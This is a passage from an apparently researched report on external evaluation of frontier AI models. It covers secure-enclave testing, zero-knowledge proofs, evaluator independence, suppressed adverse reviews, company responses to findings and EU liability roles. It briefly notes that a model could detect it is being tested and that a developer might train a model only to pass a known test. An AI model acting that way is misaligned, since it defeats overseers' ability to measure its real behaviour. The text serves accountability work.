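AVERI's test ran on one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud, in a machine whose Intel processor encrypted the memory. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see Gemini's parameters, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers. AVERI decrypted and graded the answers to its own prompts.

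Trask and colleagues don't report the number of prompts or Gemini's scores. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but it doesn't show how safe Gemini is.

#### How much it slows the model

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%. They took the figure from a 2023 article by Nvidia, the chip's maker, and didn't measure it in the pilot. The figure is plausible for simple tests, since it is close to the 3% loss that Cai and colleagues measured.

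Deeper tests slow the system more. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report measurements on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight chips. Protection slowed ordinary use by 6.7%, but it slowed the model by 33.4% when evaluators also recorded its internal activity. The encryption mainly slows traffic between the main processor and the AI chips, and the recording tool adds much more of it. The tool itself slows the model more than the protection does. In one set of timings, a job took 0.445 seconds at full speed, 1.567 seconds with the tool attached, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the protection. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave service, but these figures are less favorable than Nvidia's.

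Older hardware was far more expensive. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave couldn't use an AI chip, so their prototype ran a compressed Llama model on ordinary processors. Running it there cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an AI chip. Similar processors without an enclave cost $2.61, and the paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares that price with the AI chip's.

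#### How much AVERI had to trust Google

An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chipmaker conspire against them. In the Gemini pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer. Google's services also verified the attestation, and nobody outside Google could rebuild every part of the system software to confirm its fingerprint. Gemini relied on proprietary code that Google would have struggled to rewrite, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. Trask and colleagues disclose all this, and AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

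The pilot therefore protected well against accidents, such as a forgotten log that later becomes training data, but less well against a developer determined to cheat. Nothing suggests that Google tried to cheat, but an enclave in another company's cloud, with independent verification, would be more convincing.

Enclaves also have flaws. *Crossroads* (2026) reports that researchers have found hardware weaknesses that leak data or let an attacker forge an attestation. Software mistakes can be just as serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems in an enclave system for WhatsApp, eight of them severe. In one case, the system took its own fingerprint before loading a settings file, so an insider at Meta could have used the file to run malicious code without changing the fingerprint. The audit report explains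 how the problems were fixed, but a buyer should ask who audited the enclave as well as who tested the model.

### Cheaper and stronger alternatives

| Method | Cost | Strength | Maturity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | Low, mostly lawyers' time | Deters leaks but can't prevent them, and a leak may go unnoticed | Routine |
| Restricted research interface | Moderate, since the developer has to build it and review requests | Protects the developer well, but usually shows it the evaluator's code | Used in real studies |
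| Supervised reading room | High for each visit | Good for documents, though the developer may see what the visitor reads | Familiar from lawsuits, uncommon for testing AI models |
| Secure enclave | A few per cent more computing for simple tests, plus legal and code review | Protects both sides if the chip and software are sound | In commercial use for running models, at the pilot stage for evaluations |
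| Zero-knowledge proof | Orders of magnitude more computing than running the model | Very strong evidence that the computation was correct, but current schemes don't hide the test | Research on small models |

A contract is useful alongside any of the other methods. Hurel and colleagues recommend clauses requiring that data be destroyed after the test and that any security incident be reported promptly. They also found no shared international standard for giving evaluators access, so each pair of organisations has to negotiate its own terms.

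A restricted research interface lets an outsider ask questions about private data without seeing it. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a study of the French video platform Dailymotion. Researchers wrote their code using made-up data, and Dailymotion reviewed it and ran it on the real records. The researchers received the results and found that the algorithm didn't disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The arrangement avoided a long legal review, but Dailymotion could have refused the question, as a company with something to hide probably would.

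In a supervised reading room, an expert examines confidential material on the company's premises or on a locked-down computer and leaves with only approved notes. American courts often let experts inspect source code this way. The method suits contracts, training records and incident reports, which need human judgement more than computing power. A neutral intermediary could read the material instead and tell each side only what it needs to know. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this requires no new technology, but that developers would have to give up some control and everyone would have to trust the intermediary.

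#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model's parameters, then runs the model on a question and produces a proof that the answer came from parameters with that fingerprint. The evaluator can check the proof without learning anything else about the parameters. Nobody has to trust a chipmaker.

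The main obstacle is the amount of computing these proofs require. *Agent-OSI* (2026) puts it at orders of magnitude more than the original computation, which rules out routine tests of large models. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes an enclave-based system, also concludes that general-purpose proofs can't yet handle the work that system is meant to do. Another drawback for evaluators is that the developer has to run the model, and Bucknall and colleagues found that the two auditing schemes they examined let the developer see the whole test. These proofs are therefore more useful for showing that a company ran the right model than for keeping the questions secret.

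#### Which one to use

Enclaves are the most practical way to protect both sides today. Google Cloud (2026) has built a service with Apple that runs AI models under this kind of protection. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that hospitals can use a similar system to test medical AI on patient data. Tests that look inside a model are less developed. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* judges the hardware ready for production but says the tools for such tests still have to be built and tried out.

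Most buyers don't need an enclave. A hospital can write new questions for each round of testing and get a contract that forbids the developer to train on them. A government institute that has spent a year writing questions about biological weapons can't replace them so easily, and a leak could be dangerous in itself.

### What the tests leave unsettled

#### Whether the tested model is the one later sold

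An attestation can identify the model in the enclave, but the developer could later sell a different one. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the commercial service in an enclave too, which would refuse to load any model whose fingerprint didn't match the one in the public log. That would largely prevent model substitution, but only if the company served every customer this way. Changes to filters or standing instructions outside the enclave would still go undetected.

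A cheaper check is to send some non-secret prompts to both the enclave and the public service and compare the answers statistically.

#### Whether the training records are complete

If Anthropic agreed to search its training data for Mestre's drafts, it could load the data into an enclave, Mestre could load the drafts, and both would learn only whether there was a match. A match would answer his question. If there was none, he would know that the drafts weren't in the files Anthropic had loaded, but not whether Anthropic had loaded everything. A zero-knowledge proof of the same search would have the same limitation.

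To close this gap, someone would have to link the records to the finished model, for example by recording fingerprints of the data during training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could help verify claims about training, but they wouldn't help with models already trained without them. For those models, an investigator has to look for missing records in other ways, such as by comparing storage logs, purchase records and what staff say.

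#### Whether the agreed test was the right one

An enclave can prove that a program ran as agreed, even if the program was a poor test. A hospital would learn almost nothing about how a model handles drug doses from the Gemini prompts about weapons and hate speech. Both sides also have to approve the code, so a developer can veto a test it expects to fail. Secrecy stops a developer from training on the questions, but a model could still detect that it is being tested.

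*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) tries to answer questions people have that a proof doesn't settle. It puts an AI auditor inside the enclave, where it can read private files and answer an outsider's questions about them. In trials on software from academic conferences, the system could tell the correct code from code from a different project. It could also be used, for example, to check whether a company's incident records mention wrong doses. However, the answers are only as good as the auditor, which is itself an AI model that somebody has to evaluate.

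## Judging an evaluation done by someone else

Most buyers will read an evaluation that somebody else did, often because the seller sent it to them, and few will test a model themselves in a secure enclave. The seller will probably call the evaluation "independent". That word can describe work by a government laboratory with its own copy of the parameters, or by a consultancy that the developer pays and that needs the developer's permission to publish.

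### Five questions to ask

1. Who chose the evaluator? A developer that can pick from several will be tempted to pick the one whose methods suit it.
2. Who paid, and what other business do the two have? Free use of the model is a kind of payment too.
3. What could the evaluator see and do, with which version of the model, and for how long?
4. Who could edit the report, delay it or stop it? This power is editorial control, and a developer can hold part of it, such as the right to remove certain passages.
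5. What followed? A finding is more useful to a buyer if the developer fixed the fault and somebody checked the repair.

Who paid for an evaluation and who could edit the report matter more when the results are favorable. If a developer pays an evaluator and can edit the report, and the report still describes a serious fault, the fault is probably real, because both sides had a reason to play it down. A favorable report produced under the same conditions is much weaker evidence. The system may be sound, but the evaluator may also have looked in the wrong places, or the developer may have removed the worst findings.

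It also helps to know what the evaluation was for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, gives three uses for outside assessments: confirming a company's own results, adding an independent method, and supplying expertise the company lacks. Virologists who help a developer write its biology test may do excellent work, but they aren't checking up on the developer.

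### What evaluators want in writing

On 18 September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access like that of its staff. The letter sets five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
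| Independence | The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern it, have no other significant business with it, and don't make any payment depend on its findings. |
| Several viewpoints | Companies embed more than one organisation, each with relevant expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with staff. |
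| Transparency | Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, within a time limit. |
| No retaliation | Companies don't sue or stop the funding because a finding is unflattering. |
| Access | Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior staff who do similar work, and can talk to employees in private. |

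Many of the signatories work for evaluation organisations and would gain from more of this work. But the first condition would cost some of them money, since it rules out selling other services to the companies they evaluate.

The letter cites the Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of how such conditions can be written as defined terms. It lists three early adopters: Transluce (in an evaluation concerning mental health), SecureBio (in its principles for working with companies) and METR (in a report on risks inside four AI companies). The signatories want terms like these to become standard and enforceable, and they think far more work is needed. When an evaluator says it follows AEF-1, a buyer can ask for the terms the developer signed and for any exceptions. An evaluator that cites no standard may still have good terms, but the buyer has to read the whole agreement to find out.

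### How much assurance an audit gives

Even an evaluator with perfect terms can only be as sure as its evidence allows. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an evaluation's conclusions deserve. These differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
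| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Auditors look mainly at a particular system and rely heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted and cover more of the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
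| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the result | Not yet feasible |

"Frontier" here means no more than about a year behind the best systems.

AAL-4 isn't feasible yet, so no audit of an AI company can currently rule out that the company deceived its auditors. In the Gemini pilot, for example, AVERI had to accept some of Google's code without inspecting it. Audits are still useful, because a company that lies to auditors runs a real risk of being exposed by an employee or a later investigation. But a buyer should ask what the auditors checked themselves and what they accepted from the company without checking.

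Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and want the finding to lapse when one of them stops being true. Under that rule, an audit of Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 would have lapsed on 1 July, when the model came back with a new filter. Few evaluations have such an expiry condition, so buyers usually have to supply their own, for instance by treating a result as expired when the model version or a safeguard changes.

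Brundage runs AVERI, which audits AI companies, and several of his co-authors work for other evaluators, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. The safeguards they propose for auditors' independence include disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms that stop a company shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

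### METR's terms with four companies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the most advanced AI agents. In May 2026 it released its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR was unusually frank about the terms it worked under, so the report is a good one for practising the five questions.

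METR designed the exercise, and the companies agreed to take part but did not pay for it. METR is funded mainly by donations, has not accepted money from AI companies, and turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models. A company that resented a report could stop providing this, but METR would keep its staff and income.

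METR had good access by the standards of the time. Each company let it use the company's most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what their models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. They received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But they kept other powers:

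- They could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- They could leave at any point before they had approved the use of their information, and METR would not reveal that they had taken part.

METR also restrained itself. It acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

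These terms affect some uses of the report much more than others. METR stands by its overall conclusions, and no company could rewrite them, so a regulator interested in the industry as a whole can give them considerable weight. The report is much less useful to a bank deciding between Google and OpenAI, because METR deliberately avoided material for that comparison. A lack of criticism of one company is weak evidence that METR found nothing to criticise. And since a company could withdraw without any public notice, readers can't tell whether a fifth one did.

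All four companies were free to refuse, so an evaluator that demanded more might have had nothing to publish. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and wants clearer standards for later pilots. Many evaluators tell readers far less about their terms, and if a report doesn't mention redactions, the evaluator may have been barred from disclosing them.

### What readers see when bad reviews disappear

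Accurate reviews can still mislead as a group if adverse ones are less likely to be published. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 reviews, 70 clean and 30 adverse, and companies let 90% of the clean ones appear but only 40% of the adverse ones. Readers then see 63 clean reviews and 12 adverse ones, so 16% of the published reviews are adverse, compared with 30% of all the reviews carried out.

In general, if a share *a* of all reviews is adverse, and adverse and clean reviews have probabilities *p* and *c* of being published, the adverse share that readers see is

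ap / (ap + (1 − a)c)

With the figures above, this is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.63) = 0.16. The table keeps *c* at 90% and varies *p*.

| Adverse reviews that appear | Adverse share readers see |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 30% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 40% | 16% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 0% | 0% |

Only the ratio of *p* to *c* matters. If companies released 45% of clean reviews and 20% of adverse ones, readers would see half as many reviews, but 16% of them would still be adverse. Readers therefore can't tell whether a company is hiding bad reviews just from how many it publishes.

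Redaction can have the same effect on a published review. If companies removed the worst findings from four of the 12 published adverse reviews, so that those four looked clean, the adverse share would fall to 8 out of 75, or about 11%.

In the original example, 25 reviews are never published, and 18 of them (72%) are adverse. Readers who know that a review took place but was never published therefore have good reason to suspect that it was adverse. They have no such warning if they don't know about the review, so a silent exit leaves readers worse off than an announced one. Medicine had the same problem with drug trials, and leading journals responded by refusing to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance. AI evaluators could announce each evaluation before they know the result. Until they do, a buyer can ask a developer to list every outside evaluation of the model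 in the past year, including those it didn't publish and those that ended early.

Nobody knows the real values of *p* and *c* for AI companies, but one published adverse review shows that *p* isn't zero, at least for METR and Anthropic. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI doing research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

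### The pledges of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the companies began to promise more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The Forum's letter cites posts in which Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella also favoured embedding. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

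Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the private negotiations. The companies were afraid that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposals under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

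Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and the talks were moving quickly, so the companies may have asked for more than they got. Their fear that secrets will leak is reasonable, since an evaluator can't forget one developer's methods when advising another. But staff would find it hard to speak freely if a company employee watched every interview, which is why the Forum asks for private conversations in its letter. Banning evaluators from working at two companies at once would protect secrets and interfere less with the evaluation, but it would also make it harder to compare companies, and there may not be enough qualified people.

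Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the facts a company most wants to keep secret can be the ones an evaluator needs to judge the risk. A dispute over one evaluation that autumn shows how much of a report such secrecy can affect.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that Anthropic could still require redactions of sensitive findings. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who saw only one would have misunderstood the arrangement.

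In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. It saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed researchers. It neither asked for nor received the chance to use the unreleased models.

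METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The Forum's letter would allow redactions only for a short list of critical interests, so a right to redact anything non-public is broader than its signatories want, even if Anthropic used it only for real trade secrets.

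#### What a reader can still conclude

Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three. Brinsa gives several of the reasons, and some deserve more confidence than others.

One piece of evidence that a statistician can at least dispute is a composite benchmark score, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

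METR also estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. It called this estimate subjective. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the question, and some of the evidence is hidden. An outsider cannot tell whether 60% would have been a better estimate. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The direction of any bias is hard to predict. A company may prefer a low figure for its rate of progress, because fast progress looks dangerous, or a high one, because it impresses investors and, in Anthropic's case, supports its public argument that the industry should slow down. These opposing incentives make it somewhat less likely that the redactions all push the result in one direction, but they don't allow anyone to check the result.

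The access did uncover something no customer could have found. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of double. METR read the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version sounded more certain than the private one, though it wasn't false, and readers learned this because an evaluator had seen both.

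#### Parliament asks for the rest

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote, calling it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

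Sharing a commercial secret with a parliamentary committee is risky, so this refusal is easier to defend than a refusal to show the material to anyone else at all. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality terms as METR, could read the hidden evidence and report whether it supports METR's conclusions. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but would no longer depend on a single organisation's judgement. The Forum's condition that companies embed several evaluators serves the same purpose. Anthropic has said it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

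### An evaluator that is also a customer

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator on 18 September, the day the Forum published its letter. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic chose Accenture partly because Accenture knows how businesses use AI. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

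*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Accenture, the evaluator, is also Anthropic's largest user of Claude Code, and that Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly. Anthropic said in its announcement that the money should come from pooled or government funds, which don't exist yet. On its face, the arrangement fails the Forum's test that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company.

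Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion and could survive losing this contract, so it is less dependent on Anthropic than a small laboratory would be. The larger worry is that Accenture helps clients deploy Claude, which gives it a reason to avoid concluding that Claude is unsafe to deploy. Financial auditors face a milder version of this problem because the companies they audit pay them, but law and professional standards restrict what else they can sell to those companies. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report.

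| | METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed | Accenture at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | METR's donors | METR's donors | Anthropic |
| Other ties | Free use of the companies' models | Free use of Anthropic's models | Major customer of Anthropic, and helps others deploy AI |
| Access | Best internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information | Scores, training metrics and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Comparable to an employee's |
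| Company's power over the report | Can remove non-public information or leave silently | Can remove non-public information, but METR can disclose that it did | Unsettled at the time of the announcement |

Evaluators can work without the developer's money. AVERI took no compensation for testing Gemini and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It is unclear how many evaluators donations could support. Donors may also have views about AI, so readers should check who funds an evaluator even when no developer does.

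### Whether an evaluator can be a check at all

Some critics think even METR is too close to Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers with a flat no, arguing that METR isn't independent enough, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw altogether if it had to be as independent as the law requires accountants to be, because an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally count as having a conflict of interest.

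Personal ties to an AI company can make evaluators gentler without their noticing. METR published an adverse review of Anthropic in May and partly disagreed with the company in November, which is some evidence against a serious effect. The field is also small, so a rule excluding everyone with friends at an AI company would rule out many of the people able to do the work. A sensible compromise would be to keep people with close personal ties to a company off its evaluation and to disclose any other ties to readers.

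The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisor over an unwelcome report, but Anthropic can end METR's access, though doing so would somewhat hurt its reputation. Anthropic also doesn't have to act on what METR finds. Only a law could change that, as some proposed bills would. METR's findings can still be accurate without such a law, so the objection is more a reason to doubt that METR could stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous than to doubt what METR reports.

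Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Interviews with a company's researchers are valuable but hard for anyone else to repeat, so an evaluation is easier to trust if it combines them with a published test.

### What companies do with the findings

An evaluator can have excellent terms and still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for signs that evaluations had led to change. Stephen Casper, who led the earlier work on the limits of black-box audits, and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

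Most of those findings gave a company nothing to fix. The researchers counted 211 as adverse, meaning they were based on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

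A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously would not count. Governments did little better. The researchers could document some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

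This does not prove that companies ignored 86% of serious findings. A company may fix a fault without announcing it, to avoid helping attackers find it in older versions or giving a plaintiff evidence to use in court. It may announce the fix but not credit the evaluator. It may already have been working on the problem, or may have solved it in the next model through a broader change in training. Evaluators also find faults privately before a model's release, and if the company fixes them right away, the faults and fixes may never appear in a published report.

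The study therefore gives a minimum for the share of findings that companies acted on. They documented proper responses to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. If they had also dealt with half of the other 154 without documenting it, the share would be 57%. The 14% is still a poor result for outsiders, because a buyer can't rely on a repair without knowing about it.

A buyer who finds a worrying evaluation can often check whether a particular fault it reported is still there. If the evaluator published the test, anyone with an ordinary account can rerun it on the current version, provided the terms of service allow it. If the fault remains, the buyer doesn't need the developer to confirm it. If the fault is gone, the buyer should try variations of the test, in case the developer only trained the model to pass the original. If the test is secret, the buyer can ask the developer what it changed,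 when, and whether the original evaluator has retested the model.

Casper's team also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Even voluntary procedures would help. A developer could agree to answer each serious finding within, say, 60 days, either describing the fix or explaining why it disagrees, and the evaluator could publish that answer beside the finding.

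### Reviews by the US government

The US government also reviews models. Its reviewers don't depend on the developer for income, and they may know about threats that no private evaluator has heard of. But the government hasn't published the framework it uses, so an outsider who learns that a model has been reviewed can't tell what the reviewers tested, what result would have worried them, or whether they could have demanded changes.

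CAISI, by contrast, published enough about its tests of GLM-5.2 for other people to repeat much of the work and criticise its choices. Parts of a security review have to stay secret, for the same reasons that private evaluators hide their questions. But the government could publish the subjects a review covers, the access the government gets and the consequences of a poor result without helping anyone cheat or build a weapon.

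A customer whose supplier mentions such a review should ask which agency carried it out, when, on which version and with which safeguards, and whether it led to any change. The review counts as government approval only if the reviewers had the power to refuse it.

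## Deciding who is responsible when one party holds the evidence

Even a good evaluation doesn't settle who is responsible if the system later injures someone. Philosophers usually hold a person responsible only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or could have found out, what was likely to follow. A driver whose brakes fail without warning meets neither condition, but a driver who ignored a warning light for a month could have learned of the danger and stopped driving.

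In a commercial AI system, different companies meet these conditions for different parts of the same event. A hospital controls its chatbot's instructions but may not know the developer's test results. The company hosting the model can change how it runs without the hospital or the developer noticing.

### Many hands and learning machines

Helen Nissenbaum (1996) described an early version of this problem in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. Organisations build computer systems from parts that other people wrote, so a failure may not be any one person's fault. This is known as the problem of "many hands". One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software had errors, but the manufacturer had also left out hardware locks used in earlier models and tested the machine badly.

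To keep people accountable when many share the blame, Nissenbaum wanted a clear standard of care for software, and strict liability for the kinds that can do serious harm. Under strict liability, a victim gets compensation without having to show that anyone was careless. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she later wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, applies her analysis to machine learning.

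Manufacturers are normally responsible for what a machine does because they can predict its behavior. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that if a machine keeps learning in use, eventually neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control it, so neither can fairly be blamed. He concluded that society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

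Most commercial models don't change their parameters while they answer questions, but their developers still can't predict every answer. The usual reply to Matthias is that a company chooses to sell an unpredictable product and can be held responsible for that choice. This reply is persuasive for familiar kinds of failure. A developer knows that language models sometimes invent numbers, even if it can't foresee which patient will get a wrong dose as a result.

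Secrecy can create the false appearance of Matthias's gap. If the developer's records show that the model often gets doses wrong for kidney patients, then somebody knew about the errors, but the patient can't prove it.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, explain why even the companies involved may not know whom to ask. Each company can usually see its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps one step further. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the limit of this view the "accountability horizon". For example, a university may buy exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. If the recognition works poorly for some groups of students, so will the monitoring software, and the university may notice only when students complain. Researchers can't easily supply the missing information either, because they have documented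 few of the relationships between AI companies (*Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, 2026).

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the user. A supplier may keep the risk confidential, or may not know that it created one. The risk may also arise only when several companies' technologies interact. A court order to disclose documents helps when a supplier has kept the risk confidential, but much less when nobody wrote it down. In that case, someone has to test the combined system.

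### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. The "provider" is usually the developer, but a company can become one by putting its name on someone else's system. "High-risk" systems are those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and many that serve as medical devices.

| Role | How a company gets it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a training data summary. The most capable models also need risk assessments, incident reports and security. |
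| Provider of a high-risk system | Does the same with a system for a high-risk use | Manage risks, document the system, make it record logs, design it for human oversight and monitor it after sale |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Uses the system for its own professional purposes | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, report serious incidents and keep logs for at least six months |

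A downstream modifier, meaning a company that changes somebody else's model or system, can take on a provider's duties in two ways.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that further trains an existing general-purpose model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. Cursor says that its training of Composer 2 used about three times as much computing power as training the base model did, which is about nine times the threshold.

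Many developers keep their computing figures secret, so a modifier may be unable to calculate a third of the original model's figure. In that case, the guidelines instead use a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model belongs to the most capable class, and a third of 10²³ otherwise.

A company also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital could do the last of these without training anything, by turning a general chatbot into a tool for calculating doses. The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly prohibited customers from putting the system to high-risk use. If the terms of service include a sentence prohibiting this, the hospital can have a provider's duties but no right to the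 documents it needs to fulfil them.

Cobbe and colleagues warned that the draft Act would make companies far down the supply chain answer for design decisions they couldn't influence. The final Act partly meets this objection by giving developers of general-purpose models duties of their own. But these developers owe information to the companies that build systems on their models. A hospital that buys a finished chatbot has no direct claim to that information and must rely on the seller's instructions.

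The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them (Yoo, 2026, *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*). A buyer should check whether a duty is in force before relying on it. Authorities enforce the Act, and an injured person can't use it alone to claim compensation. A separate EU law covers such claims.

### Missing evidence under the Product Liability Directive

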